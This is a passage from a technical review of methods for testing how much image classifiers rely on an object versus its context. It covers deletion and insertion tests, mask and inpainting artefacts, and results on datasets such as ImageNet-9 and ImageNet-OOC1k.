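Results also change with the network and the details of the test. *Grad-CAM* reports fewer box errors for Grad-CAM than for gradient maps on VGG-16 (56.5% against 61.1%), the opposite of what Fong and Vedaldi found on GoogLeNet. In the 2019 comparison by Fong and colleagues on 4,952 PASCAL VOC photographs, extremal perturbations had a hit rate of 88.0% on VGG-16, compared with 86.9% for RISE and 86.6% for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the highest hit rate of the three, at 90.4%. Differences this small are a weak reason to choose one method over another.

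### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues argue that tests like the pointing game can't reveal the true cause of a classification. If a network labels a car correctly because of the road, a map that marks the road is right, but the pointing game counts it as a miss. They propose two tests that use the network's own output.

The deletion test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, starting with the highest, records the class probability after each step, and computes the area under the curve. A smaller area is better. Suppose a map of the duck photograph ranks the duck first, and the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.20, 0.10 and 0 as each third of the image is removed. The area is 0.25. If another map ranks the duck last, the probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.80 and 0, which gives an area of 0.70. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores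 the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues applied both tests to the ImageNet validation images:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

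Occlusion came last in every column. This is fair evidence against using a large patch to rank pixels, but the only patch tested was 64 pixels wide, nearly twice as wide as the patch in Fong and Vedaldi's comparison. RISE also used about 18 times as many runs per image as occlusion on ResNet-50. But Grad-CAM did better than occlusion with a tiny fraction of the computation.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharp maps score better on the deletion test and spread-out maps on the insertion test, which helps explain RISE's high insertion scores. The ImageNet results in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) fit this pattern. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, but its deletion score of 0.044 was worse than the 0.014 of ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, which pass the classifier's score backwards through the network.

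### Judging masks with more masks

The deletion test also relies on masking. RISE estimates which pixels are important by blacking out parts of the image, and the deletion test then evaluates the result by setting those pixels to a constant. If a flat fill pushes the network towards "crossword puzzle", it lowers the deletion curve whether or not the removed pixels mattered. A method that uses a similar fill may therefore score well partly because it identifies where that fill lowers the curve most.

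The deletion test can mislead when patches are hidden with grey. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's results, hiding patches in random order hurt ResNet-50's performance more than hiding the most salient ones first, so by that test the random order would be the better explanation.

Petsiuk and colleagues recognise part of the problem. For insertion they use a blurred canvas, because an oval piece of a photograph on a plain one might look like a balloon. They kept the constant fill for deletion, because a good classifier can often reconstruct small blurred areas from their surroundings. Repeating the test with another fill and including a random order would show how much of a method's score comes from the masks.

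### Maps that fall on the object anyway

A map can also highlight the object for reasons unrelated to how the network classifies the image. Always pointing at the centre of the image hits the object in 69.6% of PASCAL VOC photographs, because people tend to put their subject in the middle. A method that favours the centre, or strong edges, would therefore look good on many datasets even if the network relied on the background.

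Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, tested how attribution methods respond to changes in context. They used 3,602 photographs from ImageNet-9, which has versions with other backgrounds, and 10,149 photographs in which they had corrupted the background with fog, snow, blur or noise. For each attribution map $A$ and object outline $M$, they calculated the share of importance that fell on the context:

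$$V_C = \frac{\sum_i A_i (1 - M_i)}{\sum_i A_i}$$

The five methods were Grad-CAM, two of its relatives, guided backpropagation and FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers. When black pixels replaced the whole background, the methods still assigned it more than 30% of the importance. Noise and average-colour backgrounds gave similar results. In correctly classified images, the background's share stayed about the same whether the background was the original or came from a random class. These shares are therefore a poor measure of how much useful evidence the background contains.

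Some of the 30% may not be an error. A black background makes the object's outline sharper, and a network may use that outline. Enlarging a coarse map also spreads importance across the edge of the object. The shares still helped to compare networks. With one of the methods, the context share was above 60% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-9 and below 40% for one trained on the larger ImageNet. The network trained only on ImageNet-9 also lost more accuracy when the background changed.

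Adhikari and colleagues didn't test occlusion. On a black background, a black patch that doesn't touch the object changes no pixels, so the classifier's score doesn't change. Grad-CAM can assign a nonzero score to the same area. But occlusion has its own bias, because a grey patch changes more pixel values over a brightly coloured duck than over grey water. Even a network with random weights might therefore react more strongly when the patch covers the duck.

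Comparing a trained network's maps with those of a network that has learned nothing useful can reveal this kind of bias. If the maps look alike, they reflect the image or the method rather than what the network learned. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that Grad-CAM passed such a test in one experiment. Its maps for a network trained on correct labels had almost no correlation with those for a network trained on random labels. Maps from extremal perturbations also changed a lot when Fong and colleagues randomised VGG-16's weights. Passing the test shows that a method's maps depend on what the network learned, but not that they mark the right region.

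Some testers construct images in which they largely know which parts the classifier uses. In *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) cover part of the object in ImageNet photographs and require that an explanation not overlap the covered part. This test assumes that the network ignores the cover, which missingness bias makes doubtful. The tennis ball on a black background is a cleaner test, and occlusion with small patches failed it.

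### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, and its results don't always carry over to transformers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares methods on a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny. On WM-811K, a collection of semiconductor wafer maps, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.492, about the same as the 0.480 for a random order. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights between tokens across all layers, scored 0.221.

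The choice of layer may explain part of Grad-CAM's failure. When a vision transformer computes its logits from an extra token, the image tokens from the last layer don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero. A tester has to take the gradients at an earlier point in the network.

Attention rollout wasn't reliably better either. On 200 images of defective products from another collection, MVTec, RISE beat both rollout and a map of the last layer's attention. This result favours methods that need only the model's outputs, but the paper's deletion scores have the mask problem too. Token dropping gives occlusion a further advantage on a transformer.

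### Using occlusion to check another map

Grad-CAM takes little compute, so it is useful for finding features to test. *Grad-CAM* describes a network trained on search-engine images to tell doctors from nurses. The maps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

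A few targeted masks can test whether the regions highlighted by an attribution map support the label. In a photograph of a truck, contrastive excitation backpropagation marked the back bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi hid the bumper, the "truck" probability rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper wasn't supporting the label as the map had suggested. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", their optimised mask marked a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. When they masked each object by hand, hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. They suggest that the training photographs for "chocolate sauce" contain more spoons than jars, which would make the spoon useful context.

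## How can a whole object or its context be removed fairly?

To compare directly how much a classifier relies on the whole object and on the whole context, the tester has to hide the whole duck in one copy of the photograph and everything except the duck in another. A sliding patch doesn't allow this comparison because it hides only a piece of either at a time, and a bigger patch soon covers parts of both.

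### Four versions of one photograph

The full design uses the intact image, the object alone, the context alone, and an image with neither. Suppose the "duck" logits are:

| | Context visible | Context removed |
|---|---|---|
| Object visible | 9 | 7 |
| Object removed | 3 | 0 |

With the context visible, the duck adds 9 − 3 = 6 to the score. An occlusion test would measure a drop of 6 if its mask fitted the duck exactly. With the context removed, the duck adds 7 − 0 = 7.

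The context adds 9 − 7 = 2 when the duck is visible and 3 − 0 = 3 when it isn't. The 2 is more useful for ordinary photographs, where the duck is visible, and the 3 matters more if something might hide it.

The interaction between object and context is 9 − 7 − 3 + 0 = −1. Separately they add 7 and 3, but together they add only 9, so part of their evidence overlaps or one interferes slightly with the other. Each adds 1 less when the other is present, so the object adds 6 instead of 7 and the context adds 2 instead of 3. Averaging each pair gives the Shapley values, 6.5 for the object and 2.5 for the context.

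### Why "neither" is hard to define

An image with both object and context removed is all fill, but the classifier still produces a "duck" logit for it, which may not be 0. If a plain grey image got 2, the object alone would add 5 instead of 7, the context alone would add 1 instead of 3, and the interaction would be 9 − 7 − 3 + 2 = +1. Object and context would then seem to reinforce each other, even though the other three scores are unchanged.

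Blurring the whole photograph is a poor substitute for a blank image. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) blurred 2,000 whole photographs, and the average probability of the original class was still 0.32, compared with about 0.001 by chance. Inpainting can't fill in a whole photograph because it needs some visible pixels to continue from. On a vision transformer, the tester can drop every image token and keep only the extra token that produces the logits. This gives a single definite score, but the input is unlike anything in the model's training data.

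The contributions of 6 and 2 are the safest to report because calculating them doesn't require the "neither" image. The tester should calculate the other two contributions and the interaction with at least two different blanks, and shouldn't interpret the interaction if its sign changes from one blank to another.

### A box around the object

The easiest way to remove an object is to cover its bounding box, which many datasets already include. But a rectangle around a duck also contains the water under its bill and behind its tail. A circular object fills only 79% of its box, and a thin diagonal one fills far less. The "context only" image therefore lacks some context, often the part closest to the object. If the classifier used that part, the test wrongly attributes some of the context's effect to the object.

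The box also reveals the object's size and proportions. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured this effect using nine broad classes, so random guessing would be 11% accurate. They trained one network on cut-out objects on black backgrounds, so it should have learned nothing about real backgrounds. It still classified about 23% of photographs correctly when boxes covered the objects. A network trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds got about 15% right. Xiao and colleagues attribute these results to the size of the box. Scraps of background around the training objects may have contributed to the 23%, since the researchers checked the cut-outs by hand only for the test images.

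One version of these images fills the box with copies of a strip of background instead of black. This avoids a flat patch without bringing in any pixels from the object. However, the repeated strips have visible seams and don't restore the missing context.

### An exact outline

A segmentation mask hides only the object's pixels and leaves the surrounding context in place, but the hole has the object's shape. For example, a black mask that exactly covers a pair of sunglasses still looks a lot like sunglasses.

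Balasubramanian and Feizi designed an experiment to measure the effect of this outline. They used photographs that the network ResNet-50 classified correctly:

1. Cover the object with its exact mask and measure the accuracy.
2. Cut the mask, which is 224 pixels square, into four pieces of 112 by 112 pixels and move each to the opposite corner. The hidden area stays the same, but its outline no longer resembles the object.
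3. Measure the accuracy again, and compare the two results for black, grey and layer masking.

The broken mask usually uncovers part of the object and hides part of the context. This alone should change accuracy, so the gap between steps 1 and 2 can't measure the outline's effect by itself. The comparison in step 3 is still informative because all three kinds of masking leave the same pixels visible. If breaking the mask raises accuracy less with black masking than with layer masking, the black outline was probably helping before. Layer masking, which keeps the hidden pixels out of the network's later layers, had the lowest average accuracy with the exact mask and the highest with the broken one, so the researchers conclude that it depends least on the outline.

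The direction of the error differs between classes:

| Class | What the mask adds | Accuracy with the object hidden | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | the outline, in a colour close to the real one | too high | overestimates reliance on context |
| Obelisk | the outline, in a colour close to the real one | too high | overestimates reliance on context |
| Prairie grouse | a black bird shape, which the network labels "black grouse" | too low | underestimates reliance on context |

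For sunglasses, the mask itself can lead the network to keep the correct label, so a tester who trusts the mask would conclude that the face was enough. For the prairie grouse, the surroundings may well support the right label, but the black shape adds evidence for a different one. For T-shirts, accuracy could even be higher under the exact mask than under the broken one.

In the four-image example, an outline that added 2 logits would raise the "context only" score from 3 to 5. The object would then seem to add 4 instead of 6, and the context alone would seem to add 5 instead of 3.

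Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated the experiment on a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches, and the outline still seemed to help the model recognise sunglasses and megaliths. Outlines matter less for classes such as pizza and crate, where the object fills most of the photograph and the mask has no distinctive shape.

A rectangle or a much wider mask would hide the outline, but it would also cover the nose and ears next to the sunglasses, which may be the context the tester wants to keep. On a vision transformer, token dropping leaves a gap with stepped edges, which hides the outline's details but still reveals the object's approximate position and size.

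*Salient ImageNet* (2021) describes a test that adds random noise to a region instead of blacking it out. For one class, moderate noise on the main object lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points, while the same noise on other features lowered it by at least 41.5. This is good evidence that the network was sensitive to those other features. But the noise left the object partly visible, so the 4.6-point figure doesn't show how accurate the network would be with the object removed.

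### Filling the hole with a plausible background

Inpainting leaves no flat patch and, if it works, no outline. Agarwal and Nguyen compared it with three simpler fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They used a segmentation network to outline each bird, replaced the bird's pixels, and then used the classifier Inception-v3 to label the altered photographs.

| Fill inside the bird's outline | Correct labels |
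|---|---|
| None (intact photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

They conclude that inpainting removes more of the bird's distinctive features than blur or grey. This is convincing for blur, which leaves some of those features visible. Grey probably produced extra correct labels because it preserved the bird's outline. But lower accuracy doesn't always mean a fairer removal. If the reeds around a bird do help identify the species, some labels should still be correct after the bird is fairly removed. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, perhaps because it disturbed the classifier most, and nobody knows which of the four results is closest to the true accuracy from context alone.

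An inpainted hole can also be less realistic than a flat one. *Inpainting Insights* measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a network extracts from two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. Compared with real photographs, photographs with randomly chosen superpixels hidden scored 30.5 when the holes were filled with flat colours, 56.5 with the older inpainter DeepFill, and 6.7 with the newer LaMa. Agarwal and Nguyen had used a version of DeepFill. But a low distance doesn't prove that an inpainter removes objects, because one that restored every photograph perfectly would score close to zero.

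### When a plausible fill contains the object

There are usually many plausible ways to fill a hole. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, therefore define the score without region $r$ as an average over all of them:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\bigl[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, \hat{x}_r)\,\bigr]$$

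Here $x_{\setminus r}$ is the visible part of the image, and $\hat{x}_r$ is a fill sampled from a generative model according to how likely it is given that visible part.

This average estimates the classifier's output if region $r$ were unknown, but the four-image design needs the output if the duck were absent. Suppose 30% of the plausible fills for a duck-shaped hole in a pond contain another duck. If those images get a logit of 9 and the others get 3, the average is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.8, so the duck seems to add 9 − 4.8 = 4.2 instead of 9 − 3 = 6. Even a perfect generative model would produce this error, because ducks are common on ponds.

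Chang and colleagues compared six fills: the average colour, blur, random colours, the average of nearby pixels, and two kinds of generative model. On 1,000 photographs with pixels removed at random, the two generative models kept the probability of the correct class highest. Their ability to restore what was there is useful for repairing scattered gaps in an object that is still mostly visible, but it is a fault when the aim is to remove the object. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their results can only be as good as the generative model.

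If the mask misses small parts of an object, the inpainting model is more likely to redraw it. In one photograph in *Inpainting Insights*, the mask covered three rose hips but missed some pixels along their edges. LaMa redrew the rose hips from these pixels, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. When the mask extended 8 pixels further, LaMa filled the hole with background and the confidence fell sharply. *Corner Cases* (2025) similarly describes widening each mask with a 15-pixel kernel, which moves its edge outwards by about 7 pixels.

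### Newer inpainters

Diffusion models start from random noise and refine it step by step into an image. Their fills can look very realistic, but the models often put an object in the hole. *ReMOVE* (2024) shows fills that a Stable Diffusion inpainter produced from different random starting points. The inpainter often replaced the unwanted object with a different one and only sometimes with background. Because the result varies with the starting point, one run per photograph is not enough to judge such a model.

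The context can lead an inpainting model to put the removed object back. *CLIPAway* (2024) gives the example of removing a person from a surfboard, where the model may insert another person because surfboards usually have people on them. This is the worst case for testing context, because the fill restores the object where the context predicts it most strongly. Xiao and colleagues had avoided learned inpainting for this reason in 2020, expecting that an inpainter might fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

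The shape of the hole can have the same effect. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal*, call this mask-shape bias and show examples in which a diffusion model redraws the removed object from the mask's silhouette. An exact mask can therefore bring the object back, even though the mask's outline disappears from the finished image. *Outline-Guided Object Inpainting with Diffusion Models* (2024) uses this tendency on purpose. Its diffusion model could fill in an object even when only the outline was visible and noise replaced the background.

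Yuan and colleagues trained a diffusion model to give similar results whether the mask was exact, widened or reshaped. They tested it on 300 images that each had a matching version without the object, made by hand or with a physics engine. They compared each fill with that version using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look.

| Inpainter | LPIPS distance from the version without the object |
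|---|---|
| BrushNet, diffusion | 0.149 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, diffusion | 0.104 |
| LaMa, not diffusion | 0.092 |
| Diffusion model trained by Yuan and colleagues | 0.084 |

LaMa is small by current standards, with 27 million parameters, but its fills were closer to the ground truth, as measured by LPIPS, than those of the two standard diffusion models. A tester should therefore choose an inpainter for how well it removes objects, not for how new it is. LPIPS doesn't measure how often the object reappears, though, so a fill can score well overall and still contain part of the object, such as a bird's beak.

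Large holes are harder to fill fairly than small ones. One test of attribution maps uses Stable Diffusion to repaint part of a photograph so that the classifier switches to its second-choice label. According to *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), when more than half of the image is repainted, Stable Diffusion often causes the switch by simply adding another object.

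Some generators also change pixels outside the mask, as *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) warns. If they change more when the object is large, large objects will seem more important than they are. Agarwal and Nguyen's formula for combining the images avoids this problem:

$$\bar{x} = x \odot (1 - m) + \hat{x} \odot m$$

Here $m$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and $\hat{x}$ is the generator's image. Every pixel outside the mask comes from the original photograph. This may leave a faint seam at the edge of the mask.

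### Removing the context

Removing the context is harder for an inpainter than removing the object, because it must generate a whole scene around the object. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried this with photographs of birds, DeepFill spread feathers and beaks across the background. An "object only" image made this way contains extra evidence for the object, so its score may be too high and the context may seem to matter less than it does.

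A flat fill can cause the opposite error. For a photograph of a freight car, Agarwal and Nguyen's classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.832. Greying out the background lowered this to 0.003, although the car was still visible. The probability fell less when they inpainted the same regions, so the grey itself probably caused part of the drop and made the classifier seem more dependent on the background than it was.

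Placing the object on several plain backgrounds is a reasonable compromise. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) uses black, white and a noise pattern. The tester could instead paste the object into a photograph of a different scene, but that adds new context as well as removing the old. If a duck's logit falls to 4 on a motorway, the tester can't tell whether the missing water or the added motorway caused the drop.

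An object or its context can be removed most cleanly when the original image is a composite. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, worked mainly with images in which other researchers had pasted birds or cars onto backgrounds. They could change the background by repeating the pasting step, without guessing how to fill the hole left by the removed part. But the pasted images are artificial, so a classifier may treat them differently from photographs.

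### Controls for the mask

The most important control is a second mask of the same shape and area, placed over the context away from the object and filled in the same way. Agarwal and Nguyen's results show why this is needed. They moved a 53-pixel patch across 1,000 photographs, considering only positions outside the object's bounding box. The probability changed by an average of 0.09 with a grey patch and 0.04 with an inpainted one. Since both patches hid the same pixels, the grey probably caused much of the difference.

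Suppose hiding the duck lowers the logit by 6, and placing a duck-shaped mask over open water lowers it by 1. The difference of 5 measures how much more the duck matters than an equal area of water. It isn't a corrected value for the duck, because part of the drop of 1 may come from losing the water rather than from the mask itself. Several control positions are better than one, because a mask may lower the logit more in the middle of the image than in a corner.

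This control doesn't work if the object fills more than half of the image, and it can't match a mask that covers the entire context. For tests that replace the background, Xiao and colleagues instead compare two edited images of the same cut-out object. One uses a background from another photograph of the object's class, and the other uses a background from a random class. Both images have cut edges, so the edges can't easily explain a difference in accuracy.

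### More than one fill

The fills should also differ in kind, not just in colour. *Inpainting Insights* reports LIME explanations of a photograph labelled "band-aid" using eight flat-colour fills, either black or taken from parts of the image. None of these explanations ranked the band-aid first, but the one that used inpainting did. Each flat fill could resemble the colour of the band-aid, and each left its outline visible.

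A better set of removal methods might include a flat colour, an inpainter and, on a transformer, token dropping. A second inpainter of a different type is also useful. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* removed objects from scenes with a diffusion model, then repeated the experiment on 1,306 scenes with another type of inpainter. The main findings about which objects mattered to vision-language models stayed the same, so they probably weren't artifacts of the first inpainter.

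A person also has to check that each object is gone, or an object detector can do this for large collections. The classifier under test is unsuitable for this check, because discarding every image that it still labels "duck" would throw out the photographs in which it recognises ducks from the water. Wang and Lu sensibly discard failed and visibly damaged removals, but they also keep only the images where removing the cue lowered the logit by at least a set amount. That suits their aim of tracing a known effect through the network's layers, though it would inflate an estimate of the effect's usual size.

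### Enough images, with a margin of error

One photograph can't show what a classifier usually does. The tester should calculate the contribution of the context separately for each photograph, since all four versions share the same duck and the same pond, and then average these differences. With $n$ photographs, an average difference $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation $s$, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

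$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the context adds 2 logits on average with a standard deviation of 3, then 25 photographs give an interval from 0.8 to 3.2, and 400 photographs give one from 1.7 to 2.3. Running each photograph with three fills doesn't triple $n$, and ten frames of the same duck count for little more than one. The interval covers only the random variation from choosing photographs. If every grey mask adds 1 logit, a larger sample will narrow the interval without removing that error.

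### Shadows, reflections and second ducks

In a photo of a duck on a pond, the tester should remove the duck's reflection and shadow along with the duck, even though the reflection counts as context. A classifier might recognise the duck from its reflection, and an inpainter might use the reflection to draw a new duck. Either would raise the "context only" score, and the tester would wrongly attribute the increase to the pond. The "object only" image should also leave out the reflection, so that its effect isn't attributed to the duck. Hiding only the reflection in an extra image shows whether it affects the classifier's score.

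Any other members of the class must also be removed, because a "context only" image with one duck left on the pond still contains the object. Some ImageNet photographs show two dogs but have a box around only one, and Xiao and colleagues removed such cases from their background-only test images by hand.

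## What do tests on whole datasets find?

Tests on thousands of images show that image classifiers rely mainly on the object but also use its context, to an extent that varies widely between classes. A large recent test is ImageNet-OOC1k, which Bersch and colleagues built from ImageNet photographs and ran on 35 models. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points when the images showed only the object. When they showed only the context, six representative models still picked the right label out of 1,000 for 13.3% of the images on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. When objects were placed on new backgrounds, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least similar pairs of object and background than for the most similar.

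### Building the images

Bersch and colleagues started from ImageNet-S, a collection of segmentation masks for ImageNet's validation photographs. To make the context-only images, they removed each object and filled the hole with an inpainting model. Automatic inpainting often left remnants of the object or repeated textures, so a person chose the region to remove, reran the model where necessary and kept only the 1,137 backgrounds that looked right.

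The object-only images showed each cut-out on black, on white and on a noise pattern. Accuracy was about the same on all three, so the colour of the fill probably causes little of the 12-to-16-point loss. The cut edges, which are the same in all three versions, may cause some of the loss.

They then pasted objects from 918 classes at random positions onto 260 of the backgrounds, which gave 953,862 composites. Each object was at most half as wide and half as high as the background, and covered about a tenth of it on average.

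### What "less similar" means here

The similarity scale comes from the classifiers themselves. A classifier's last layer holds a list of weights $w_c$ for each class, and the logit for that class depends on how well the image's features match these weights. The distance between classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten networks on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they ranked the classes by their distance from the object originally there. If a pond came from a photograph of a duck, for instance, a goose would be near the top of the ranking and a truck much lower.

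Some decline in accuracy is expected with this scale. If "duck" and "goose" have similar weights, a pond that raises the "duck" logit also raises the "goose" logit, which helps the classifier recognise a goose. The same pond doesn't help it recognise a truck, and adds evidence for a rival label. The loss of accuracy is real, but other kinds of mismatch may not produce it. When Bersch and colleagues ranked the classes by their distance in WordNet instead, accuracy fell at first and then rose again.

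They also checked whether the result holds for networks that had not supplied the weights. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points for the eight weight-supplying networks they tested, and by 13.3 points for 21 models from unrelated families. With a scale built from three other networks, which had learned their features without labels, accuracy fell by 12.0 points on average, compared with 14.5 on the original scale.

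### Checking for editing artefacts

Every composite has a pasted object, so pasting can explain the decline only if its effects get worse as the distance grows. Bersch and colleagues measured 18 properties of the composites, including the object's size, position and outline. None correlated with distance more strongly than 0.027.

They also fitted a regression that allowed for placement and size, and for some backgrounds and cut-outs being harder than others. This reduced the average decline from 14.5 to 9.9 points, mostly because of the differences between cut-outs. About a third of the raw decline therefore seems to come from harder cut-outs being more common at large distances. Finally, they measured how sharply colour and brightness changed at the edges of the objects in 30,000 composites. Allowing for this changed the slope only from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks.

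These are good checks, and the decline remained in all 35 models. However, they can't rule out that a goose also fits a duck's pond better than a truck does in lighting, scale and viewpoint. The drop in accuracy from the intact photographs to the closest composites is a poor measure of the effect of context because it includes any accuracy lost to the pasting itself.

### Backgrounds with the opposite effect

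Although accuracy declined with distance on average, it rose on 76 of the 260 backgrounds and fell or stayed flat on the other 184. The steepest declines were mostly on nature scenes, while rises were more common on streets, rooms and other human settings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that a forest sets up stronger expectations than a room, where many kinds of object are plausible, but they haven't tested this.

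When the classifiers mislabeled context-only images, about a quarter of the wrong labels were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object's class. This share was only 2.9% when Bersch and colleagues shuffled the true labels between backgrounds. A background therefore often narrows the choice to a group of related classes without identifying the right one.

### Recognised in part, then overruled

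A classifier may detect the object in a composite and still give the wrong label. Bersch and colleagues tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on 75,000 composites. They applied its last layer to every image token as well as to the extra token that normally produces the label. In some of the mislabelled images, many image tokens pointed to the correct class. The correct class was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases.

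They then tried a rule that sometimes switches to the runner-up when the tokens supporting it form a compact cluster. The rule corrected 4,277 errors of this kind and made 456 correct labels wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, but they chose the rule's settings on the same images, so the gain on new images may be smaller. Most of the decline with distance came from other images, in which few tokens supported the object.

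An occlusion test on an image where the background overrules the object may well show negative drops over the background.

### Recognising objects without objects

Zhu, Xie and Yuille had studied the same question years earlier with older networks, in *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016). They trained some networks only on objects and others only on backgrounds. The networks were much better than people at choosing the right label from the background alone, but people did better when shown only the object. The networks had an advantage on backgrounds because they had trained on photographs from the same collection and learned which scenes tended to go with which labels.

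Xiao and colleagues point out two limits of that study. It focused on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and hid the objects with large black rectangles, which can bias the result. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, includes several versions of each photograph to separate these effects. It has 450 test photographs for each of nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish.

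| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | intact | intact |
| Only-BG-B | black box | intact |
| Only-BG-T | box filled with strips of background | intact |
| No-FG | black, in the object's outline | intact |
| Only-FG | intact | black |
| Mixed-Same | intact | from another photograph of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | intact | from a photograph of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | intact | from a photograph of the next class in the list |

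Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand are the pair described earlier, in which both images have cut edges. Here are the results for two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on its photographs of the nine classes:

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
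| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Gap between the last two | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The gap was 6 to 14 points for the five networks trained on ImageNet and 12 to 22 points for the five trained on the nine classes.

The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 13.9 points of accuracy when each background was replaced with one from the same class (Original to Mixed-Same), and only another 6.0 when the background's class was random (Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand). The cut edges may have caused the first drop, but the change in context may also have contributed. The classes are so broad that a desert bird pasted onto a lake counts as matched if the lake came from a photograph of another bird. The 6-point gap therefore probably understates how much the original background helped.

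### Why training on all of ImageNet helps

Both copies of ResNet-50 were about equally accurate on the original photographs, but the one trained on the nine classes relied much more on the background. To find out why, Xiao and colleagues trained on 144 narrow classes instead of 9 broad ones, which reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Adding more photographs of the same classes hardly changed the gap.

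They leave open whether training on photographs of other classes makes the difference, which seems plausible. ImageNet includes scenes such as "lakeside" and "seashore", so a network trained on them gets examples of water labelled as something other than a bird or a fish. A network trained on only the nine classes has to assign one of them to every image.

The choice of labels could also explain part of the difference on Only-BG-T. About 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong to the nine groups. If labels outside those groups count as wrong, the ImageNet-trained network's correct label of "lakeside" for an empty lake is scored as an error.

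### The 87.5% and the 35%

On ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of the objects, they could choose a background that made the network output the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, because it counts an object if even one background in the collection had this effect. The most misleading insect background changed the label to "insect" for only about half of the objects that weren't insects. Still, the 87.5% figure shows that a clearly visible object is rarely enough to determine the label on every background.

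They also report that about 35% of the photographs needed their background, meaning that the network labelled the original correctly but failed when the same object was on a random background. "Needed" is a little strong, because the random background may have supported a wrong label and the cut edges may have caused errors too. The network might have labelled some of these objects correctly on a plain background.

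The 35% figure also comes from a network trained on the small version of ImageNet-9. For the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the share is at least 96.2 − 76.3 = 19.9%, but its exact value can't be calculated from the published accuracies.

More accurate networks were better at labelling backgrounds alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was wrong. They seem to have improved at using both context and objects. Training on Mixed-Rand, where the background doesn't predict the label, reduced reliance on the background far more. It raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the original photographs.

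### Volleyballs and dog breeds

Averages over many classes hide the cases where context matters most. *Corner Cases* removed the objects from ImageNet's validation photographs by inpainting and ran the network ConvNeXt-Base on what was left. The classes it still recognised best included snorkel, bobsled, maypole, volleyball, basketball, canoe and gondola. The classes that depended most on the object were mainly dog breeds, such as Chihuahua and basset.

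The difference makes sense because a volleyball is small, and a court with players around a net remains when the ball is removed. A living room or a lawn may suggest a dog but not which breed. The classifier may also have succeeded on some images because the object was still there, since the inpainting missed any object without a bounding box.

Classes with small or off-centre objects tended to keep more accuracy after the removal, but the correlation was weak. Hard ImageNet, a 2022 collection by Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, concentrates on such cases. According to *Corner Cases*, it covers 15 ImageNet classes with strong context cues, and its creators attribute classifiers' reliance on context to the objects being small and off-centre.

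To test size directly, *Corner Cases* shrank the contents of each bounding box and pasted them into the centre of an inpainted background. The background came either from the same photograph or from another class.

| Width of the pasted box | ConvNeXt-Base, own background | ConvNeXt-Base, other background | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels, 6% of the image | 59.6% | 20.2% | 45.8% | 11.8% |
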